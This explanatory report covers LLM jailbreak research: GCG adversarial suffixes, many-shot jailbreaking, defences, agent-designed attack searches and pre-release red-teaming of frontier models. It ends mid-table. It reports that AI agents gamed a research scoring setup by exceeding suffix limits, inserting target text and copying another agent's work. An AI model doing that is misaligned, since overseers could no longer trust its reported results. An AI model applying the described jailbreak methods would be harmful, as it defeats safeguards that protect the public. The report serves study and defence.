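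Carlini and colleagues also attacked open-weight chatbots that accept pictures, and these attacks succeeded every time. Such a chatbot converts a picture into the same kind of internal numbers that it uses for words. Some sets of these numbers evidently produced forbidden output, but it was still unknown whether any sequence of actual words could do so too. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text search would find such sequences.

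*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the June paper's conjecture about a month later, using a search called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, listed first and second on the June paper, also co-wrote this one. The conjecture was a real prediction made before the attack, but it was based on experiments with pictures and weak searches, not on an account of why safety training fails.

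### How greedy coordinate gradient works

The attacker starts with a request that the model would refuse and a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with that opening. In symbols, it tries to minimise the loss

L(suffix) = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

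where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole opening, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order. A lower loss means a more probable opening.

The objective covers only the opening of the answer, because a harmful request can have many answers and Zou and colleagues expected that a model that began by agreeing would continue. Later research on models' internals has tried to explain this tendency. The opening repeats the request because, if the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could succeed by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Zou and colleagues credited earlier work for the idea of a compliant opening, including manual jailbreaks and the papers by Carlini and Wei. Whether Wei and colleagues' theory played any part is a separate question.

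A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes, far too many to test. GCG starts with a meaningless placeholder and improves it one token at a time. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would lower the loss most. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore takes a random sample of the replacements with the best estimates, runs the model on each resulting suffix to measure its real loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest.

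In the invented example below, the current suffix has a loss of 2.30, which means the model gives the compliant opening about a 10% probability.

| Candidate swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss measured by running the model | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 2.53 | 8% |
| B | 1.60 | 1.61 | 20% |
| C | 1.90 | 0.92 | 40% |

A has the best estimate, but it makes the suffix worse. The search keeps C and starts the next round from there.

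To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests. They began with one request and included another each time the suffix worked on all the current ones. They also added losses from more than one model, so that the suffix would depend less on the quirks of any one model.

The procedure does not use any explanation of why the model is vulnerable, so it would run the same way whether refusals failed because of competing objectives, mismatched generalization or something nobody had thought of.

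### What the search found

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings that a model should not produce and 500 harmful requests. They ran the white-box tests on two small open-weight chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 100 strings, they searched for an input that would make the model produce it word for word. GCG succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. The two searches are almost the same, except that at each step AutoPrompt tries replacements at only one position, chosen in advance, while GCG considers all positions.

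The researchers built one suffix per model from 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones, counting any reasonable attempt at an answer as a success. GCG's suffix worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. The suffix from AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, also worked on 98% for Vicuna, but only 35% for Llama 2. The older method could therefore jailbreak Vicuna once somebody gave it the right objective.

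Zou and colleagues suggest why nobody had done so earlier. Most research on attacking text models had aimed to fool classifiers, where an attack is interesting only if the altered text keeps its original meaning. A string of nonsense matters much more if it gets a chatbot to give a harmful answer, but powerful chatbots with safety training were still new.

They then tried the three suffixes on closed chatbots. They had built two of them on Vicuna models of two sizes, and the third on those models and two from Guanaco, another open-weight family. The table shows the percentage of 388 test requests on which each method succeeded.

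| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

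The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. The bottom row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, and these extra tries raise its success rates. The researchers gave the attack even more chances on PaLM-2, a Google model, by generating eight replies to each prompt and needing only one to comply. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

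The plain instruction is close to what users were already doing by hand. The automated search had the same aim, but produced a far more effective attack on every model except Claude 2. One suffix even contained similar wording, a readable instruction to restate the request and put "Sure" in front of it. The search had started from an arbitrary string, and its objective did not reward readable English.

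The attacks still took some trial and error. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and got nearly all of them to work. To get their published Claude 2 example, the researchers had to prepare the conversation by hand before using the suffix. Success on closed models also depended on how long the search ran. It rose during the first half of a run and then started to fall, even though the loss on the open-weight models did not rise again, probably because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the models used in the search.

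### Why transfer proved unreliable

The word "universal" in the paper's title led many readers to expect that a suffix built on one model would work on most others. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open-weight models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They repeated the search with three of the original combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, made three suffixes from each, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. They used a classifier to judge the answers instead of searching for refusal phrases, a method they criticised in the earlier work.

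Only some suffixes transferred to other models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and on one model each from the Gemma and Starling families, the average gain was zero. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of the Llama 2 chatbot. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

How developers train a model to refuse seems to explain part of this. Vicuna learned mainly by imitating ChatGPT's replies, and Meade and colleagues found that models trained on examples of good answers were easy to attack even when they refused most harmful requests. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had also been trained on preferences between replies, and were much harder to attack. Even a search run directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. Vicuna was already an easy target,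 since it gave harmful answers to about 12% of unsafe requests without any suffix.

GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI had trained it on preferences too. Zou and colleagues had already offered a likely reason. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies, so it resembled GPT-3.5 more than an unrelated model would, and research on image models had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its imitations. If this is right, the most striking result of 2023 depended partly on the choice of Vicuna. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the explanation by building similar imitations of other chatbots and seeing whether attacks on those chatbots improved.

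The disagreement over Llama 2 is harder to settle. Zou and colleagues reported an 84% success rate on new requests for the same 7-billion-weight chatbot that Meade and colleagues found very hard to attack. The studies used different requests and judges, and single runs of the search vary a lot. Meade and colleagues argued that most runs of GCG failed to find suffixes that transferred well, and that researchers should report results over several runs and many models. They did not claim that transferable suffixes don't exist.

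*Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against these searches, reports that suffixes built on three open-weight models worked well on those models but failed completely on versions that had received a small amount of further training. Because the work is about defence, this may not hold for every routine update. The same suffixes could still transfer to some models with other designs, and the suffixes built on Llama-3-8B transferred best. An attacker therefore can't assume that a slightly retrained version of the original model will be easier to attack than a model with a different design.

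### Disclosure, patches and filters

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published, and expected the examples in their paper to stop working. The New York Times (2023) reported that they held back some suffixes to limit misuse. But they released the code that searches for suffixes, so blocking the published ones could not stop people from making new ones. They told the newspaper that nobody knew of a systematic way to prevent all such attacks.

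Outsiders can't easily tell what the companies changed. A company might have trained its model against known suffixes, or might be filtering inputs and outputs, without announcing either, so Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from closed models. Zou and colleagues thought they had seen one such filter. Claude's public website sometimes rejected a message before the model had produced anything, while Anthropic's API did not seem to apply the same check.

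One obvious defense is to filter out unreadable text. A language model can estimate how probable a text is, and a typical suffix is far less probable than ordinary writing. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which is about sentiment classifiers, describes ungrammatical triggers as easy to detect with simple rules. Researchers have also proposed randomly changing a few characters in a message, which makes many of these attacks fail.

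Attackers can get around a readability filter by searching for readable text. Three years before GCG, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people. Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about detectors in general, because every detector of adversarial images had eventually failed. Attackers had searched for inputs that fooled the detector and the classifier together. A filter can still make an attack take more time and computation, and it would stop someone who merely copies a suffix from a paper.

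### Searches that AI agents design

Researchers soon developed more than 30 variants of GCG, most of which changed how the search chooses or tests candidate suffixes. Other researchers had a language model write readable jailbreaks and revise them based on the target's replies. This approach doesn't need gradients, so it can be used against closed chatbots.

By 2026 AI agents, systems that can write and run code for long periods, were also designing the gradient-based searches. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to improve on GCG and its successors. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the agent the code and scores of 33 earlier methods and set a fixed limit on computing for each test. The agent wrote a new program to search for suffixes, ran it, looked at the score and tried again, typically for about 100 rounds.

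One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks messages for other systems. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got the checker to pass 47.5% of these as safe, while the agent's best methods from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%. The earlier methods had scored better on the request used for development, so the agent's advantage was that its methods worked better on new requests. Passing the checker is only part of a jailbreak, because the chatbot behind it could still refuse.

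In another experiment, the agent developed search methods on an artificial task, forcing small open-weight models to produce random tokens. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best method succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning. Zou and colleagues had reused a finished suffix on a new model, whereas here only the search method carried over, and it needed full access to the new target to find new suffixes.

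The agents got these gains mainly by combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, and the few original ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search improving again. The library of earlier work helped a lot. On one model, Claude's best method reached a loss of 0.12 with the whole library, but only 2.12 when Claude started from GCG alone, even though it could search the internet. The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged more original work because it made the agent run a complete attack to test each idea.

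People also had to monitor the scoring. Late in one run, Claude began to use suffixes longer than the rules allowed and to start each search from its previous best answer. This lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put the target text into the starting input until the researchers told it to stop. In another run, it looked at the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same computers and tried to build on them, until the researchers restarted it from an earlier point.

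All the methods these runs produced need gradients, so an outsider attacking a closed chatbot would still have to rely on transfer from another model.

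## Who found many-shot jailbreaking, and how?

Researchers at Anthropic and a few academic co-authors published many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, after privately briefing other developers. The attack puts the real request after a long series of invented dialogues. It became practical only once companies had released models that accept very long inputs, so the researchers found it after release. Other researchers had described shorter versions in 2023.

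### What prompted the work

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, began with the growth of context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once. They report that the largest windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. Anthropic's blog post released with the paper, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), gives a more cautious figure of a million tokens or more for some models then available.

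The researchers wanted a simple, easily studied example of the risks that long inputs might bring. They chose an attack that already existed in a short form and made it longer. They mention competing objectives only as the basis of another attack to combine with theirs, not as a reason for trying this one.

Anil and colleagues don't say when they first saw the attack work. They tested it on a GPT-4 preview from November 2023 and cite OpenAI documentation they consulted in January 2024, so at least part of the work dates from that winter. Their main target, Claude 2.0, was already public in July 2023, when Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on it. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues call the episode a cautionary tale, because a seemingly harmless update had introduced a weakness that developers hadn't anticipated or explored before deployment.

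The idea for many-shot jailbreaking probably came from inside Anthropic. Thirty of the 34 authors on the paper's first public version listed Anthropic as an affiliation, and three of those 30, including the lead author, also had posts at the University of Toronto. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the four without an Anthropic affiliation, writes in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, a page on his website, that he only ran tests on open models and helped to answer reviewers.

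Anthropic's staff also had an unreleased model without safety training, which they used to write the hundreds of harmful answers, although they note that an open model could do the same job. The basic attack also needed access through an API, the interface for programmers, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites didn't let users insert an invented conversation history. That would have put off some, but not all, of the hobbyists who revised DAN. Anthropic thought that other people would probably find the attack soon, if they hadn't already, and gave this as one reason for publishing.

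### The few-shot versions of 2023

All these attacks rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. A model shown three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth. Each example is called a shot. An invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with a harmful request is also a shot, and it sets a pattern of compliance.

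*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, a survey that Rao, Vashistha and colleagues first posted in May 2023, describes "few-shot hacking". In its example, an attacker shows a model sentences with the wrong emotional labels so that it will mislabel the next one. This corrupts the task but doesn't obtain anything the model was trained to refuse, so it isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here. The survey also lists an attack from *Jailbroken* with "few shot" in its name, which suggests that Alexander Wei and his co-authors had tried prompts with examples by July 2023. Rao and colleagues drew on many users' posts but give no source for few-shot hacking. It is unknown whether users were already sharing such prompts.

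A closer forerunner appeared in October 2023. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if a model can learn a harmless task from a few examples, it might learn to misbehave in the same way. By their account, they had the idea before they ran the experiment. They inferred it from a well-known property of language models, not from a theory of why safety training fails.

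Their figures come from a revised version of their paper that cites work from April 2024, so they may have run some of the tests after Anthropic ran its own. On requests from AdvBench, the success rate against GPT-4 was 0% with one demonstration, 1% with five, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. They couldn't use twenty on the three small open models they tested, because ten or fifteen demonstrations filled the models' 4,096-token context windows.

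The revised paper also estimates how many demonstrations should be enough. Zeming Wei and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of replying, with a small weight λ on the harmful one. Each harmful answer in the prompt is evidence for the harmful way. If each answer is more probable under that way by a factor of at least e^Δ, then a sufficient number of demonstrations k is

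k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

where ε is how far the model's expected harmfulness may remain below that of the purely harmful way. Take invented values of Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05. A model with λ = 0.001 then needs 11 demonstrations, and one with λ = 0.000001 needs 18. Making the harmful way a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only seven more examples. The derivation assumes that each way of replying ignores the earlier conversation, which is a considerable simplification.

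Wolf and colleagues had reached a more general result in 2023. They showed that if a model draws inferences from its context in a certain idealised way, then any behaviour it is capable of can be brought out by a long enough prompt. This comes close to predicting many-shot jailbreaking, though it establishes only that such a prompt exists. Anil and colleagues cite the result as related work, not as the source of their attack.

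### What hundreds of demonstrations did

Anil and colleagues tested whether a model would help with harmful activities, answer yes-or-no questions in ways that reveal traits such as psychopathy, and reply to harmless questions with insults. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered. The researchers used a second prompt to Claude 2.0 to classify each reply as a refusal or not, and these classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples.

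| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

A tester who stopped at eight demonstrations would have concluded that the attack didn't work. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. But Claude 2.0 resisted most violent or hateful requests at 205 demonstrations, so the paper's claim that the attack works "consistently" at 256 is too strong for that category.

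Other behaviours took fewer demonstrations to elicit. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the harmful answer almost every time after about 128 demonstrations. Those answers are only one word long, which is why so many demonstrations fitted into Llama 2's small context window.

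A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack worked on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. In the benchmark's published results, the best black-box attack on this model had worked 2% of the time, and jailbreaks written by people had never worked.

Success rates depend so much on the judge that the 31% here and the 81% that Zeming Wei and colleagues reported for GPT-4 don't show that one attack was stronger. The choice of judge is less likely to explain the gap between 31% and 2%. The Anthropic team used a different judge from the benchmark's, but when the two judges disagreed, the team's was usually stricter.

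The demonstrations didn't have to match the final request, provided they were varied. Examples drawn only from the discrimination category did not get Claude 2.0 to answer deceptive requests, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as deceptive ones. In most other categories, leaving out the matching examples weakened the attack without stopping it.

### The power law

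Success rates are a poor guide when an attack almost never works, because 0% in a small test could hide a real improvement. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful reply, which can be tracked even when it is tiny. They found that

−E[log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations)] = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful reply after n demonstrations, and E is an average over many requests. The left side is the average negative log-likelihood, which falls as the harmful reply becomes more probable. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how quickly it falls as demonstrations are added, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where C determines the intercept and α the slope.

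In the invented example below, K is zero. The first column of results uses C = 8 and α = 0.5, and the other columns show what happens if a developer doubles C or cuts α to 0.1. For simplicity, the table treats the average as if it described a single request.

| Demonstrations | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
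| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 1.8% |

Doubling C makes the model look about 3,000 times safer against a single demonstration, but an attacker can undo that by using four times as many demonstrations. Cutting α makes no difference with one demonstration but a large difference with 1,024. A developer could also try to raise K. If K were 3, the probability could never exceed 5%, however long the prompt.

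The example fits one-word answers best. For longer replies, the measured values ran to several hundred because they cover the exact wording of a whole answer, and a model that complies readily may still be very unlikely to choose those exact words. The law therefore describes how the attack strengthens, but finding how often it succeeds requires a separate test.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a replication of the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer open model.

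### Is it ordinary in-context learning?

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack used the same mechanism as harmless learning from examples. To check, they gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 more and more examples from six sets of ordinary questions, including trivia, logic and common sense. Its performance followed the same form of law as the attack. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites other work in which performance on harmless tasks kept improving with prompts of up to a million tokens.

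The resemblance may reflect a shared mechanism, but different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. Anil and colleagues also worked out a toy case in which a model takes one piece of information from each demonstration and averages them. The average of n noisy readings has a typical error proportional to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, and the remaining effect on expected success shrinks as 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not test whether real models work like this.

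If the attack and ordinary learning share a mechanism, a developer can't simply remove it, since users rely on it whenever they show a chatbot what they want. A shared mechanism would also explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer demonstrations, as larger models are often better at learning from examples. The effect of size is less certain than the main result, though. In an appendix, the researchers fit results from two sets of ordinary questions with a formula in which size changes the floor K but not the exponent.

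Prompt length alone may also be a cause. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 in which long, harmless context also weakened safety behaviour. Length can't be the whole explanation for Claude 2.0, because many demonstrations about discrimination did not make it more likely to comply with deceptive requests, while a varied set did.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the cause inside two small open models. They gave each model the same harmful request with increasing numbers of demonstrations and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. With one demonstration, the activations resembled those for harmful requests, and the model refused. The activations shifted steadily as the researchers added demonstrations, and at 16 they resembled those for harmless requests.

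Chen and colleagues argue that the demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful answers. The shift they measured is useful evidence, but their mathematics is less convincing than the word "proves" implies. It relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. The formula also divides the demonstrations' combined effect by their number, so it explains why more demonstrations should cause a larger shift only if some other quantity grows too.

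### Why more safety training only delayed it

Limiting the context window would stop the attack but also take away a feature that customers wanted. Anil and colleagues first looked at ordinary safety training, which lowered the chance of a harmful reply to a request with few or no demonstrations but left the slope of the power law unchanged. An attacker would need a longer prompt, but nothing in the trend suggested that a long enough one would fail.

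They then trained models against the attack, using prompts with up to ten demonstrations and rewarding harmless replies. On tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose again and the slope barely moved. These tests are limited evidence of how the models would behave with hundreds of demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that a different kind of fine-tuning might do better. If the trend holds, a developer who tests a newly trained model only with short prompts will overestimate how much safer it has become.

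Changing the prompt before it reached the model was more effective in one of the two ways the researchers tried. They tested both on prompts with 205 demonstrations, which succeeded 61% of the time without any defence. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, an idea from Zeming Wei and colleagues, reduced the success rate only to 54%. Putting a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. Anthropic reported in its post that it had put some mitigations into its own systems and was still studying their drawbacks.

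### Later defences

Chen and colleagues returned to the idea of showing the model a refusal, placing a single fixed example after the user's request. They report that this greatly reduced the success of many-shot and similar attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while largely preserving performance on ordinary tasks. They say the example shifts the model's representation of the request back towards refusal. That is hard to reconcile with how such models work, because they process text in order and later words can't change the activations already computed for earlier ones. The example may instead affect the reply because it is the last text before it.

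Position could also explain why the other prompt defences gave such different results. The refusals that barely helped Claude 2.0 came before the demonstrations, whereas the successful warning appeared both before and after them. *Constitutional adapters* describes a similar weakness in system prompts, which also come first. System prompts defended well against fixed jailbreaks in short contexts, but in long contexts the model did worse with them than with no added instructions. Defences that altered the model's activations at every token held up at all the lengths tested. These studies also differed in their models and wording, so this explanation is still a guess.

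Chen and colleagues tested closed models that are well behind those of late 2026, so we can't tell from their results how often the attack would work on current systems. A developer would have to measure that with prompts as long as its product accepts, because tests with up to eight demonstrations gave almost no indication of how Claude 2.0 would respond to harmful requests after 205 demonstrations.

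## How much did testing before release find, and how much came afterwards?

Testers have found universal jailbreaks before release, sometimes within hours, but developers publish so few details that outsiders can't count them. Most of the jailbreaks on public record were found after release. Testing gave different results for two models released in the summer of 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. Nobody found one in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 during thousands of hours of testing, but the US government restricted access to the model three days after its release, apparently because of a much narrower bypass.

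### How long do experts need?

AISI tests models from many companies, so its results allow some comparison between them. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had spent two years studying more than 30 systems and had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Some models had become much harder to jailbreak, though. Of two models released six months apart, one took AISI 40 times as much expert time as the other to jailbreak for biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies said that some models had gone from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. That is a 42-fold increase, so he was probably describing the same comparison.

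Protection also varied widely by topic and type of model. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Models that did better on capability tests were only slightly more resistant, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies concluded that the improvement came from engineering work on safeguards and that models wouldn't become safer just by becoming smarter. The weak correlation counts against the idea that jailbreaks will disappear as models become more capable, but it can't establish what caused the improvement.

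Seven hours would deter a casual user, but it is less than a day's work for a professional. AISI's staff have more practice than most attackers, who would probably need longer.

These times measure how hard jailbreaks are to find, but they don't show how many were found before release. AISI began its evaluations in November 2023, and its report covers models going back to 2022, so it must have tested some of them after release.

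### GPT-5.6: jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 9 July, gives an unusually detailed account of testing before launch. The company used automated searches, private testing firms and AISI.

The automated searches took more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. OpenAI tried the best universal jailbreak they produced on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may use tools hundreds of times. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak barely reduced the ability of the largest model in the family, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 83.6% of the tasks without it and 83.0% with it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first round of internal testing. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. The 0% applies to one known attack, and a new one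 might do better.

Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June and tested for more than a month. They could read the reasoning of the model that checks replies and see each classifier's verdict as they worked, which an ordinary attacker can't do. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were.

AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of the safety policy. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI still expected more testing to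 find similar ones.

So OpenAI released the model when a capable tester thought there were other universal jailbreaks still to find. It justified the release by pointing to several layers of defence: the model's own training, classifiers that could interrupt an answer, and systems that looked for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

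OpenAI also argued that narrow jailbreaks are much less dangerous than universal ones, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak gets past the safeguards 95% of the time on each exchange, and the exchanges are independent, the chance that it works on 100 in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This argument gives little reassurance about AISI's jailbreaks, because some of them kept working through long tasks.

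AISI succeeded quickly partly because of its access. Testers who can see why a classifier blocked a message can correct their next attempt, while outsiders have to guess. But there are many more outsiders, and they have no deadline.

This account of AISI's work comes from OpenAI. AISI's blog lists no separate post about GPT-5.6's safeguards, so it is hard to check how many rounds AISI ran or how long each took. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on its own product.

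### Claude Fable 5: no universal jailbreak, then a shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for everyone else.

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected people to find one eventually, and to find narrower jailbreaks sooner.

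The safeguards were strict partly because Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slightly misleading prompt is less likely to reach anything dangerous. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. A wide margin also creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks, since getting past the classifier to do harmless work still defeats a safeguard.

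On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, reportedly by presenting the work as ordinary code repair. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) doesn't say whether the researchers did this before or after launch. The government evidently learned of the bypass around the time of release, but that doesn't show when the researchers first got it to work.

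Anthropic's main defence was that less capable models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

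If those tests are right, Amazon's examples gave an attacker very little new. The tests show less about what else the technique could have produced, because a method that first finds easy vulnerabilities might also find hard ones. Anthropic and its partners reviewed the evidence for two weeks and saw no sign of this, but outsiders can't check their conclusion without the Amazon report.

Anthropic's description of the work as routine is also somewhat at odds with its own rules. Its list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", meaning that it has legitimate uses but a high potential for harm. The exploit in the report was therefore the sort of output that the safeguards were supposed to prevent, even though it may well have been trivial.

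What is known about the government's reasons comes mainly from Anthropic. The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It supported a legal power to block unsafe models, but argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. But Anthropic also described the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, so officials who didn't yet know how far the bypass extended had some reason to be cautious.

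During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

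There were few independent assessments of the bypass itself. Anthropic reports that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If accurate, this is a significant endorsement, particularly from part of the government that had imposed the restrictions, but it is second-hand. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor and the American response outsized, while acknowledging very limited knowledge of the specifics.

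AISI took part in testing both models. Fable 5 may have been better protected than GPT-5.6, but AISI's results don't establish this because they also depend on how long it had and how much it could see. Anthropic didn't break down its "thousands of hours" of testing by tester or say what access each one had. A fair comparison would need the same attacks on both models.

### Trying known techniques on four public models

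*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of this kind, run in July by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four public models, using harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one area of risk.

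| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
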